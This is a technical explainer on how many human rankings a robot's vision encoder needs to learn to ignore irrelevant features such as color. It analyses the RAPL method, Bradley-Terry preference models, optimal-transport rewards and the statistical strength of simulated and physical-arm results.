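# How many human comparisons a robot's vision encoder needs to ignore irrelevant features

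## How comparisons teach an encoder what to ignore

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot what a person wants without anyone having to code the goal. The person watches recordings of the robot and picks the ones they prefer, and an algorithm uses those choices to fit a reward function, which gives behavior a numerical score. If the robot uses a camera, the reward function usually takes its input from an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a short list of numbers called an embedding. Anything in the embedding can affect the reward, including features of the scene that the person does not care about.

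Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, built a simulated scene with this problem. A robot arm stands at a table with two rectangular blocks and four cubes, which are red, green or the same blue as a marked goal region. The person wants the arm to push the two rectangular blocks into the goal region together and leave the cubes alone, so only shape matters, not color. The encoder is a ResNet-18, a standard image network, pretrained to classify photographs and given a new last layer that outputs 32 numbers. Because of that pretraining, the network responds to color as well as shape. Two videos of the same push, one with red blocks and one with green, may therefore get different embeddings and different rewards.

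Color is a distractor here, meaning a feature of the scene that varies but doesn't affect what the person wants. Exclusion means that changing a distractor alone no longer changes the embedding distances or the reward that the robot relies on. Training in this experiment changed only the last layer, which multiplies the network's image features by a weight matrix $W$. If recoloring the blocks shifts those features by $\delta$, the embedding shifts by $W\delta$, so exclusion requires a $W$ that maps $\delta$ to nearly zero while still passing on differences in shape. The feedback budget is the number of queries (questions put to a labeler) needed to achieve exclusion. Tian and colleagues used a simulated labeler, a program that answers from a known reward function in place of a person.

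### The Bradley-Terry model

Nearly all of this work turns choices into a training signal with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the total rewards of two videos, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

With rewards of 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. The model predicts that the person will choose A 73 times in 100, and the other 27 account for mistakes and close calls. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 12 and 11 also give 0.73.

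The training algorithm starts with a poor reward function, computes the probability that function assigns to each choice the person made, and adjusts the network to raise those probabilities. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so the least probable choices change the network most.

The simplest design, direct reward prediction, trains one network on these labels to map images to rewards. Several papers call it RLHF, for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The network has to learn both which features matter and how to weigh them from the same few answers. In 2022, Bobu and Peng's *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* argued for separating the two steps, using human input to learn the representation first and then the task.

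### From a ranking to distances

Tian and colleagues put all their labels into the encoder. Their method, RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning), uses rankings, in which the labeler puts three videos in order of preference. The best video, $i$, serves as an anchor. Writing $j$ for the middle video, $k$ for the worst and $d$ for the distance between two videos' embeddings, RAPL applies the Bradley-Terry formula to distances:

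$$P = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)} + e^{-d(i,k)}}$$

$P$ is the probability that the middle video $j$ counts as closer to the best video $i$, the anchor, than the worst video $k$ does. Suppose the untrained encoder places $j$ at distance 2.5 from the anchor and $k$ at only 2.0, because $k$ happens to show blocks of the same color as the anchor. Then $P$ is 0.38. Training pulls the embeddings of $i$ and $j$ together and pushes those of $i$ and $k$ apart, and once the distances reach 1 and 3, $P$ is 0.88. Under a logarithmic penalty, the pull and the push each have strength $1 - P$, which falls from 0.62 to 0.12 during this training, so a ranking that the encoder already satisfies changes it little.

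A video is a sequence of frames, each with its own embedding, so $d$ has to compare sequences. RAPL uses optimal transport, which matches the frames of one video to the frames of another so that the total distance between matched embeddings is as small as possible. That total is the distance between the videos. The same matching later supplies the reward, which is higher when the robot's frames are closer to those of a preferred demonstration. The encoder has to remove color from the embedding itself, because there is no separate reward layer that could learn to disregard it.

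RAPL's formula treats the video a labeler prefers as more similar to the ideal, which is an assumption. A labeler may well prefer a video of the arm pushing the right blocks one at a time to a video of it pushing two cubes together, but the first video does not necessarily resemble the ideal more closely in every respect that matters.

### What one query is worth

Papers report budgets as counts of different things. A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A comparison asks which of two videos a person prefers, so it conveys at most one bit, as Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. Three videos have 3! = 6 possible orders, so a strict ranking of three conveys at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) applies the same count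 to $n$ objects, which have $n!$ possible orders.

In a similarity query, a person picks the two most alike of three movements, regardless of which they prefer. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced this query for robot movements in *SIRL* and trained on the answers with a rule much like RAPL's. The rule moves the representations of the chosen pair closer together and moves the third away from both.

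| Query | Possible answers | Most bits per query | Most bits in 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two videos | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Similarity query on three movements | 3 | about 1.6 | about 158 |
| Ranking of three videos | 6 | about 2.6 | about 258 |

Counting the comparisons implied by a ranking overstates how much information the ranking carries. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes how a ranking of $K$ items breaks into $K(K-1)/2$ implied pairs, which loses the ranking's joint structure. Three videos make three pairs, and three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways. Two of the eight are circular (A over B, B over C, C over A, and the reverse), so no strict ranking produces them. That leaves six possible rankings, which is less than three bits of information.

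The 25 to 150 rankings that Tian and colleagues tried carry at most about 65 to 388 bits. A comparison carries at most one bit, so a study that used comparisons would need at least 65 to 388 of them to match those maximums. A reply carries less information when the current model can already predict it. If the model gives one answer a probability of 0.73, the reply carries 0.84 bits on average, and at 0.95 it carries less than 0.3. RAPL's training rule can also lose information. For the ranking A, B, C, it requires B to be closer to A than C is, and for the reverse ranking, it requires B to be closer to C than A is. An embedding with B halfway between A and C meets both requirements, so the rankings alone may not show which end is better. RAPL gets that information from the preferred demonstrations.

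In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, a follow-up with a physical arm, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. If that means eight working hours, each ranking took nearly two and a half minutes.

### A distractor has to vary

None of these figures shows what the bits are about. A query carries information about a distractor only if that distractor differs between the videos shown. The reason is visible in the Bradley-Terry formula. Take a reward that adds up size $s$ and color $c$ with weights $w_s$ and $w_c$. The probability depends only on

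$$r(A) - r(B) = w_s (s_A - s_B) + w_c (c_A - c_B)$$

If both videos show the same color, the last term is zero and $w_c$ drops out. Every value of $w_c$ then fits the answer equally well, and no number of comparisons of the same kind would narrow it down (there is a formal proof). Similarly, if color adds nothing to either distance in a ranking, the ranking does not constrain the encoder's response to color.

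Varying an irrelevant feature does not teach the encoder to ignore it if it always changes together with a relevant one. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a person who wants a box big enough for toys but only ever compares a large red box with a small blue one. The labels then determine the sum of the weights on size and color, but not how that sum is divided between them. In their simulated picking task, the larger cube was always red during training, and a plain Bradley-Terry reward learned from images agreed with 83.3% of held-out preferences. When they swapped the colors, agreement fell to 16.7%. The two figures add up to 100%, as one would expect if the reward depended on color and not on size. Agreement fell from 100% to 5.3% in a pulling task and from 100% to 61% in a pushing task.

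Comparisons teach the encoder to ignore color when color varies independently of the preference. A reward that depends on color then predicts the wrong answer for some pairs, which raises the penalty, so training shrinks the color weight $w_c$.

When two options differ only in a color the person doesn't care about, a forced choice between them is random, and it takes several inconsistent answers to reveal the person's indifference. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) analyzes a related model in which a person cares about one of $N$ features and each comparison varies a single feature. The robot picks the right feature with probability $1/N$, and otherwise the person is indifferent between the two options. It would help to let people say they are indifferent. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a thesis on teaching robots by comparison,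 includes the answer "about equal", which is direct evidence that color is a distractor when the options differ only in color.

The rule also applies to physical corrections. When a person drags a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the table edge, takes a longer path and changes posture, and any of these could be the reason for the correction. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the objects instead. In a scene with a cup beside the laptop, none of their models learned from arm corrections that the laptop was the thing to avoid. After edits that moved only the laptop, one of the models learned a cost function close to the true one. The researchers generated the corrections themselves, so the result supports the reasoning but doesn't show how well the method would work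 with ordinary users.

### Evidence of exclusion

Few experiments directly test whether the encoder ignores irrelevant features. Most use task success, agreement with the true reward, or attention maps, all of which can look good while the embedding still contains information about the distractor.

On the cluttered table, an arm trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 65% of the time, roughly as often as one trained on the true reward, while the alternatives rarely exceeded 10%. The arm's controller received object positions directly rather than images, so the difference comes from the reward. This is good evidence that color did little harm in those scenes, but weaker evidence about other scenes. In *It's Not Just More Demos*, D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained simulated arms by imitation on two cube-handling tasks, and the arms succeeded in 96% and 90% of trials in clean scenes.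 With irrelevant objects near the target, success fell to 33% and 0%, a drop that the clean-scene results did not predict.

Agreement with the true reward is a more direct measure of whether an encoder ignores irrelevant features. Tian and colleagues compared how the true and learned rewards rise and fall across 100 videos, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. On the cluttered table, RAPL reached 0.61 and direct reward prediction 0.26. A correlation of 0.61 leaves much unexplained, and we can't tell from it whether color accounts for some of the rest. The color-swap experiment also shows that perfect agreement on familiar videos can nearly disappear when a correlation in those videos no longer holds.

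Bobu and colleagues examined the representation more directly by freezing it and measuring how well a linear layer could recover the relevant features. A good score means those features are present, but an embedding that also held a dozen irrelevant features could score just as well.

Attention maps highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to the embedding. In a simpler version of the pushing task, RAPL's maps highlighted the objects and the goal region, while those for direct reward prediction highlighted the robot arm and the background. Such maps can help spot an encoder that attends to the wrong part of the scene, but they can't show whether it ignores color, because a block's color and shape occupy the same pixels. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) had already given reason for caution in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They collected 46 claims that researchers had based on such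 maps of game-playing programs and found more direct experimental support for only three. When they altered the displayed score in one game, the program played worse but the maps stayed much the same.

The direct test of whether a model ignores a distractor is to change only the distractor and measure how much the output changes. D'urso and colleagues rendered the same moment twice, once clean and once with different lighting, surfaces or stray objects, and measured how much the robot's predicted action changed. Across 22 such conditions, the robot failed more often when its predicted action changed more, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.88 on the two tasks.

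The same test works on embeddings. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (2026) applies it to a picture of a knife and a plate, with the instruction to put the utensil on the plate. Replacing the knife with a fork moved the embedding by 0.021 in cosine distance, and replacing it with a spoon moved it by 0.064. Moving the knife, which changes what the robot must do, moved the embedding by 0.145, so the swap to a spoon had 44% as much effect as a change that matters. In a second series of edits, where visual changes accumulated, the distance reached 0.201 after the last change, a granite counter, exceeding the 0.130 for moving the knife. This encoder was not trained on rankings, but the same measurement would work on one that was.

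The test needs the moved knife because an encoder that gave every image the same embedding would show no response to color but would be useless. The tester must also be sure that the altered feature is irrelevant. D'urso and colleagues point out that a shadow may be noise in one state and a clue to an object's position in another.

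## Ranking videos of a cluttered simulated table

In 2023, Tian and colleagues tested RAPL in two simulators. X-Magical is a flat toy world in which simple shapes push blocks around. IsaacGym simulates physics in more detail, and in it a Franka arm, a common research robot, performed two tabletop tasks. The grouping task had two blocks and no deliberate distractors, and the researchers varied the number of rankings. The clutter task added four cubes and irrelevant colors, and they used 150 rankings throughout. The results therefore don't show how the number of rankings affects RAPL's performance when distractors are present.

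### From rankings to a reward

RAPL passes each frame of a video through the pretrained layers of ResNet-18, which produce a coarse grid with 512 features for each patch of the image. The network averages each feature over the grid, and a final layer turns the 512 averages into the 32-number embedding. The rankings adjust only this final layer. Because the averaging comes first, the layer can only learn to reduce a feature's influence across the whole image, not in one region.

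To compare two videos of $T$ frames each, RAPL gives every frame a weight of $1/T$ and looks for the cheapest way to match the weight of one video to the weight of the other:

$$d = \min_{\mu} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{t'=1}^{T} c_{t,t'}\, \mu_{t,t'}$$

Here $c_{t,t'}$ is the distance between the embeddings of frame $t$ in one video and frame $t'$ in the other, and $\mu_{t,t'}$ is the weight that the plan assigns to that pair. Suppose each embedding were a single number, with frames at 0, 1 and 2 in one video and at 0, 1 and 5 in the other. The cheapest plan matches 0 with 0, 1 with 1 and 2 with 5, so the distance is (0 + 0 + 3) / 3 = 1. Exact solutions are slow for real embeddings, so RAPL adds a term that favors spread-out plans, and the Sinkhorn algorithm then finds an approximate answer quickly. (The 2024 paper prints the distance with a minus sign in front, which would reverse the training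 rule if anyone coded it that way.)

This distance does not depend on the order of the frames. Ignoring the smoothing term, a video with frames at 2, 1 and 0 is at distance zero from one with frames at 0, 1 and 2. If a person ranked a video of a successful push first and the same footage played backwards last, RAPL could never give that ranking a probability above 0.5, however many rankings it had. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, point out that methods of this kind often fail to capture temporal order in long tasks, and that robots trained with them tend to abandon the goal. Their method instead uses a score called ordered coverage, which rises only as the robot passes through the stages of a demonstration in the right order.

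After training the last layer on the rankings, RAPL freezes the encoder and matches each of the robot's attempts to the closest of ten expert demonstrations. Each frame's reward is the negative of its share of the matching cost. Soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then trains the arm to maximize this reward.

### Success by number of rankings

In the grouping task, the arm should push both blocks to the goal region together and not one at a time. The simulated labeler ranks videos with this reward:

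$$r^* = -\max(d_1, d_2) - \lVert p_1 - p_2 \rVert$$

The first term is the distance from the goal to whichever block is farther away, and the second is the distance between the blocks. If both blocks are 30 cm from the goal and 10 cm apart, the reward is −0.4, with distances measured in meters. If the arm pushes one of them all the way to the goal, the other is still 30 cm away and the blocks are now 30 cm apart, so the reward drops to −0.6. If the arm instead moves both halfway to the goal, keeping them 10 cm apart, the reward rises to −0.25.

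An encoder that measures only progress toward the goal misjudges the one-block push. Tian and colleagues trained such an encoder on 500 demonstrations by matching moments at the same stage of a task. It gave high rewards to videos that showed progress but violated the preference. When they removed the grouping preference from X-Magical and kept only progress, RAPL with 150 rankings performed about as well as that encoder.

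With 150 rankings, the simulated arm succeeded at the grouping task about 70% of the time. Tian and colleagues' extended paper of December 2024 also reports results with fewer rankings.

| Rankings | Success | Most bits in the rankings | Points gained per added ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 45% | 65 | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| 50 | about 58% | 129 | 0.52 |
| 100 | about 65% | 258 | 0.14 |
| 150 | about 70% | 388 | 0.10 |

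When Tian and colleagues ran the same ResNet-18 with the same matching and demonstrations but no rankings, success stayed between zero and about 10%. The first 25 rankings thus produced most of the improvement. At the pace they reported for a physical arm, 25 rankings would take about an hour and 150 about six, so the last five hours of labeling would raise success from 45% to 70%.

The encoder may still have had much to learn when the success rate flattened. An arm trained on the true reward also succeeded about 70% of the time, so a better encoder could hardly have raised the success rate. The rank correlation between RAPL's reward and the true reward was still only 0.59 at 150 rankings. The small change from 100 to 150 rankings could also be partly chance. With 100 test runs, for example, a success rate of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points.

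Success depends on how easy a reward is to learn from as well as how accurate it is. In an X-Magical task where the robot had to keep objects out of a forbidden zone, it reached 70% success after 10 rounds of training with RAPL's reward and after 100 rounds with the true reward. It ended near 80% with both. Training may have been faster with RAPL's reward because it compares every frame with a good demonstration, while the true reward includes a sudden penalty at the edge of the zone.

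### The same rankings without the distances

Direct reward prediction used the same 150 rankings, ResNet-18 and restriction to the last layer. It was competitive with RAPL in X-Magical, but it failed with the simulated arm because the reward it learned was wrong. After 350 rounds of training, reinforcement learning had taught the arm to score highly under that reward, while its true success was still near zero.

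Tian and colleagues then doubled the labels for direct prediction to 300, and success improved slightly. They report that RAPL with 150 rankings outperformed it by 75%. This must be a relative difference, because RAPL's success rate was 70%. Direct prediction therefore reached 40% if RAPL's rate was 75% higher, or 17.5% if direct prediction's rate was 75% lower. The 17.5% figure fits better with a slight improvement from near zero. Either way, 300 labels were not enough for direct prediction to match RAPL with 150, and the experiment doesn't show how many would be.

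The attention maps give a possible reason. The last layer is linear, so applying it to every patch and then averaging gives the same embedding as averaging first. Tian and colleagues therefore computed 32 numbers for each patch and averaged them to get that patch's brightness. With 150 labels, direct prediction's map was brighter on the robot arm and the background, unlike RAPL's. With 300, the brightness shifted a little toward the blocks but remained high on the arm.

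These maps miss some effects. A patch that raises one of the 32 numbers and lowers another by the same amount looks dark even though it changes the embedding. The maps also come from the grouping task, so they aren't evidence about color in the clutter task. Attention does seem informative about distractors that occupy their own part of the image. In *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots using 14 frozen pretrained encoders, then changed the lighting or the table's texture. Robots with more of their attention on task-relevant regions coped much better.

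The comparison with direct prediction isn't quite even, because only RAPL had the ten demonstrations. Direct prediction could have used them as extra labels, since pairing each of the ten with each of 100 ordinary videos would give 1,000 comparisons in which the preferred video is already known. The demonstrations alone can't explain RAPL's success, because the same matching failed without rankings. But Tian and colleagues didn't test direct prediction with both rankings and demonstrations, so the demonstrations may explain some of the gap between 150 and 300.

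### Irrelevant colors

The clutter task is harder for the arm as well as for the encoder. Pushing two rectangular blocks with a narrow gripper is unstable, so the arm has to grasp one block and use it to push the other. The labeler's reward has the same two terms as before, now for the rectangular blocks, and a penalty for disturbing the four cubes:

$$r^* = -\max(d_1, d_2) - \lVert p_1 - p_2 \rVert - 0.1 \sum_{i=1}^{4} \lVert q_i - q_i^{\text{start}} \rVert$$

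Here $q_i$ is the position of a cube and $q_i^{\text{start}}$ is its starting position. The arm succeeded 65% of the time, which roughly matched the result with the true reward, so the correlations between learned and true rewards allow a finer comparison. In the table below, every method except direct prediction uses optimal transport for its reward.

| Method | Rankings | Grouping | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
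| RAPL | 150 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Direct reward prediction | 150 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-18 pretrained on photographs | 0 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| R3M, pretrained on first-person video | 0 | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| MVP, pretrained on first-person video | 0 | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| MVP, also trained on images of the task | 0 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The plain ResNet-18 is the most useful comparison for RAPL, because the two share the same pretrained layers and matching method. Adding a last layer trained on 150 rankings raised the correlation in the clutter task from about zero to 0.61. MVP improved much less from extra training on images of the task without any preferences. So the rankings provided information that pretraining and task images did not.

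RAPL's correlation was no lower in clutter than in grouping, while direct prediction's fell by a third. This is encouraging because it suggests that 150 rankings could be enough to handle the added colors and cubes without much loss. But we can't infer much about how many rankings the colors required, because Tian and colleagues didn't vary that number in the clutter task. Using 50 might have worked nearly as well, or 500 much better. They also didn't vary the number of distractors, so their one cluttered scene can't show whether the number of rankings needed grows with the number of irrelevant features.

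The cubes are also partly relevant, because the reward falls slightly when the arm moves them. Moving all four cubes by 10 cm lowers the reward as much as leaving the farther rectangular block another 4 cm from the goal. An encoder that discarded the cubes would therefore miss part of what the labeler wants. The right encoder for this task tracks the cubes' positions and ignores their colors, so color is the only feature of the objects that it needs to exclude in this experiment.

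The rankings may not have contained much information about color. In their task description, Tian and colleagues don't specify whether the colors changed from video to video. In their illustrated example, the arm grasps a green block and pushes a red one. If every object kept its color in all the videos, the rankings couldn't show what should happen when someone repaints an object. Color could still cause errors within a single scene, since an encoder that responds to anything red near the goal would reward the arm for delivering a red cube. RAPL's results suggest that it mostly avoided such errors.

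A color swap would have been a more conclusive test. Hwang and colleagues swapped background colors as well as cube colors in a second set of simulated tasks, and a plain Bradley-Terry reward then agreed with only 23.3% of preferences in a pushing task.

Tian and colleagues came closest to such a test when they changed the robot. They trained RAPL on rankings of Franka videos and then used its reward, without further training, for a Kuka arm, which looks different. The Franka looked the same in all the ranked videos, so the rankings did not directly train the encoder to ignore its appearance. On the grouping task, correlation with the true reward fell by about a fifth for both RAPL (from 0.59 to 0.47) and direct prediction (from 0.38 to 0.31). The Kuka still succeeded about as often with RAPL's reward as with the true one, while its success rate with the alternatives was barely above zero.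 RAPL's reward was therefore useful on a new arm but not independent of the arm's appearance, although some of the drop may come from differences in how the two robots move.

### Inputs besides the rankings

The method also used the true reward in a way that the figure of 150 rankings doesn't count. The simulated labeler ranked random triples from a query pool that Tian and colleagues had built so that its true rewards were spread about evenly from low to high. To build it, they had to know the true reward of every video, which the rankings are supposed to reveal.

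An ordinary collection of robot videos would be less balanced, because a robot that still needs training fails most of the time. Suppose a good video is one in the top fifth of the reward range. In an evenly spread pool, 20% of videos are good, and about 49% of random triples contain at least one, or 73 of the 150 rankings. If only 5% of the videos were good, about 14% of triples would contain one, or 21 of 150. Getting 73 rankings that included a good video would take more than 500 random rankings. A robot that chose its queries carefully might need fewer, but these experiments used only random queries.

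Research on image classifiers suggests that the balance of the data could matter as much as the amount. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, took networks that relied on backgrounds to recognize objects and retrained only their last layer, on a small set of images in which background and object were unrelated. This matched or beat methods that required much more computation. The procedure resembles RAPL's, but uses class labels instead of rankings. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, later found that the benefit comes mainly from better balance in the retraining data. Retraining didn't help when the new data were as unbalanced as the old.

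Balance in their experiments means balancing combinations of the label and the irrelevant feature. In one set of bird photographs, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and a balanced set has equal numbers of each bird on each background. RAPL's pool was balanced by reward alone. A pool can have an even spread of rewards while red blocks appear mostly in the good videos, and rankings from such a pool would train the encoder to associate red with high reward. A practical estimate of how many rankings are needed to exclude color therefore also has to specify how color varies across the pool.

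The arm's controller worked from exact positions instead of images, so distractors could not confuse it. In the clutter task, it received 34 numbers: ten for the arm, 18 for the positions of the six objects and six for their distances to the goal. A robot that acts from camera images has a second encoder, in its controller, where irrelevant features can do harm. Tsagkas and colleagues found that this harm was considerable. In some cases, replacing the plain averaging of features with a trained attention layer tripled success under new lighting or table textures. The 150 rankings don't account for what it would take to make that second encoder robust.

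### 16,416 weights and 388 bits

RAPL's last layer has 512 × 32 weights and 32 offsets, or 16,416 trained numbers. The 150 rankings contain at most 388 bits, about one for every 42 of those numbers. With 25 rankings, there is about one bit for every 254. Getting one bit per number would take about 6,350 rankings, or more than 30 days of labeling at 200 a day. RAPL reached 45% success with 25 rankings, so the rankings can't have determined all those numbers independently.

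They don't need to. If RAPL measured the straight-line distance between frames with features $x$ and $y$, the squared distance would be

$$\lVert W(x - y) \rVert^2 = (x - y)^{\top} W^{\top} W \,(x - y)$$

so the last layer would matter only through $W^{\top}W$, and only along the directions in which the features of different frames actually differ. If the frames vary along $k$ directions, with $k$ no larger than 32, that leaves $k(k+1)/2$ numbers to learn. The camera and the table stay fixed in the grouping task, and what moves is an arm described by ten numbers and two blocks described by six. If the features varied along just 16 directions, there would be 136 numbers to learn, and 388 bits would provide almost three for each. The real count is probably higher, because the network doesn't convert positions into features in such a tidy way, and RAPL's matching may use cosine distance. The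 calculation does show how a few hundred bits could be enough.

Most of the information in RAPL's encoder comes from pretraining. The usual ImageNet collection has about 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. Those labels contain up to 12 million bits, about 30,000 times as many as 150 rankings contain. Pretraining provides features for edges, shapes and colors, and the rankings only have to change how much each feature counts. The counts of 25 or 150 rankings therefore don't measure how many it would take to teach a network from scratch to respond to shape and not color.

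The last layer can exclude color only if recoloring a block and reshaping it change the 512 features in different directions. If the pretrained network mixes the two, any $W$ that removes the effect of color also removes some of the effect of shape, and more rankings won't help. Reducing the 512 features to 32 doesn't solve this by itself, because a random layer of that size shrinks differences in color and shape by about the same proportion. Hill and colleagues state that last-layer retraining works for classifiers when the network has already learned the relevant features but relies too heavily on misleading ones. Even then, retraining may not fully remove that reliance. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data and found that it improved accuracy for the worst-served groups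 but left the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

Tian and colleagues didn't train RAPL's last layer on top of a different or untrained network, so it is unknown how much pretraining reduces the number of human comparisons needed. Later work uses parts of the method but doesn't repeat the clutter experiment. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies optimal transport to the embeddings of pretrained video models to infer preferences that no one labeled. Luu and colleagues use a frozen R3M encoder and no human labels, and their automatic preferences improved robots' performance on a set of long manipulation tasks. R3M's reward had almost no correlation with the true reward in RAPL's tests, but those tests involved preferences about how to push, whereas Luu and colleagues reward progress along a demonstration.

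Larger reward models shift learning from the encoder to later layers. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) starts from a vision-language model with four billion weights, freezes its vision encoder and trains everything after it on human preferences. Any color information the encoder captures therefore stays in its output, and the later layers have to learn to ignore it.

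## Twenty rankings from a person on a real robot arm

In the simulated experiments, a program that knew the true reward ranked all the videos. In the last part of their December 2024 paper, Tian and colleagues replaced that program with a person and used RAPL to change how a physical Franka arm handles three objects. The person wanted the arm to lift a cup by its handle without touching the inside, to hold a bag of chips by its edges without crushing the middle, and to take a fork by the handle and lower it gently into a bowl. The person gave 20 rankings for each task, fewer than the program gave in any test.

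### From 20 rankings to 200

The arm could already do the tasks, though often in the wrong way. Tian and colleagues had recorded 100 demonstrations of each task, covering several ways of doing it, and trained a diffusion policy on them. A diffusion policy is a network that turns random noise into a planned movement step by step, so it can produce different plans for the same scene. This one took images from a camera on the arm's wrist and another with a wider view. The researchers ran the policy from varied starting positions, filmed the results and asked the person to rank the videos three at a time.

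RAPL trained its reward on those 20 rankings, then used it to produce 200 synthetic rankings of more of the robot's videos. The synthetic rankings give the policy many more examples to learn from, but all their information about what the person wants comes from the 20 real ones, which carry at most about 52 bits.

The last step was direct preference optimization, a method from language-model training that needs no simulator. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the policy's own probabilities. Let $\rho(a)$ be the probability of movement $a$ under the tuned policy divided by its probability under the original one. For a preferred movement $a^+$ and a rejected one $a^-$, training tries to raise

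$$P = \frac{\rho(a^+)^{\alpha}}{\rho(a^+)^{\alpha} + \rho(a^-)^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a setting that scales the effect of the ratios. Before tuning, both ratios are 1 and $P$ is 0.5. If $\alpha$ is 1 and tuning doubles the probability of lifting the cup by its handle while halving the probability of gripping its rim, $P$ rises to 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

Tian and colleagues tested each policy on 15 random arrangements per task. The robot sampled 100 plans, sorted them into four groups and carried out the most likely one. The person then graded the result as good or bad. The table shows the share of good results.

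| Policy | Cup | Fork | Bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no rankings | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Tuned on 100 manual rankings | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| RAPL, 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Direct reward prediction, 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Direct reward prediction, 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that RAPL needs "5x less" human preference data. This figure compares RAPL's 20 rankings with the 100 manual rankings used to tune the policy directly, without a learned reward. They didn't test fewer manual rankings. If 50 had worked as well as 100, the factor would be 2.5. For direct reward prediction, they tried at most three times as many rankings as RAPL used.

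### What 15 trials can show

If a policy succeeds with probability $p$, its score over $n$ trials has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 15 trials, the standard error is 0.13 for a score of 0.5 and 0.10 for a score of 0.2 or 0.8. On the cup task, RAPL's lead over the 100 manual rankings is one or two trials. The next table shows the difference between RAPL's score and each alternative's, divided by the standard error of that difference. Values below about 2 could easily be due to chance.

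| RAPL compared with | Cup | Fork | Bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 4.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Direct reward prediction, 20 rankings | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Direct reward prediction, 60 rankings | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Tuned on 100 manual rankings | 0.6 | −1.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

RAPL clearly improved on the base policy, and it made better use of 20 rankings than direct reward prediction did. Its advantage over direct reward prediction with 60 rankings is uncertain. If the true success rates are 67% and 50%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 130 trials of each policy, and Tian and colleagues ran 45. The tie with 100 manual rankings is also imprecise, with a 95% margin of about 19 percentage points either way on the average difference.

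The same matching method averaged between 0.17 and 0.37 with encoders that were not trained on rankings. One of these encoders, trained to match moments at the same stage of a demonstration, scored 0.6 on the bag task, the same as the encoder trained on manual rankings. The bag results are therefore weak evidence that the task required human rankings.

These standard errors reflect only chance variation between trials. Tian and colleagues report one score per method and task, so we don't know how much the results would change with a different set of 20 rankings. They also don't say how many people provided rankings. They refer to "the end-user" throughout, and they made the 100 manual rankings themselves. The study may depend on one person's judgment, possibly that of a researcher who knew which preference the robot was supposed to learn.

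The experiment shows even less about distractors. Tian and colleagues randomized the starting states of the objects and the arm, but they didn't deliberately vary colors, backgrounds or lighting, or add irrelevant objects. The starting positions had no bearing on the preference, so the reward must have been somewhat robust to that variation. Twenty rankings were enough to improve how the arm grips things in a fairly constant scene, but it is unknown whether the arm would still lift a cup of another color by its handle.

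### Time per ranking

At the physical arm's pace of about 200 rankings in an eight-hour day, 20 rankings take 48 minutes and 100 take four hours.

Judging videos is much faster than that. In *DAPPER*, by Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), people compared pairs of short videos of a simulated four-legged robot and took about seven seconds per answer. For *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) labeled most of their sets of 100 to 500 comparisons in ten minutes or less, but some sets took one to two hours.

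| Query | Number | Total time | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of three videos, physical arm | 200 | about a day | about 2.4 minutes |
| Comparison, simulated walking robot | 105 | about 12 minutes | about 7 seconds |
| Comparison, simulated robot in a large maze | 1,000 | 1 to 2 hours | 4 to 7 seconds |

Even if ranking three videos takes three times as long as comparing two, it takes only about 21 seconds of the 2.4 minutes. Most of the day probably went to running the arm and putting the objects back. If so, collecting more rankings of the existing recordings would take little time, and 30 videos can form 4,060 triples. But those triples would add no new colors or backgrounds. To teach the encoder to ignore the color of a cup, someone has to record the arm with cups of different colors, so how well the encoder ignores irrelevant features may depend more on the number of recordings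 than on the number of rankings.

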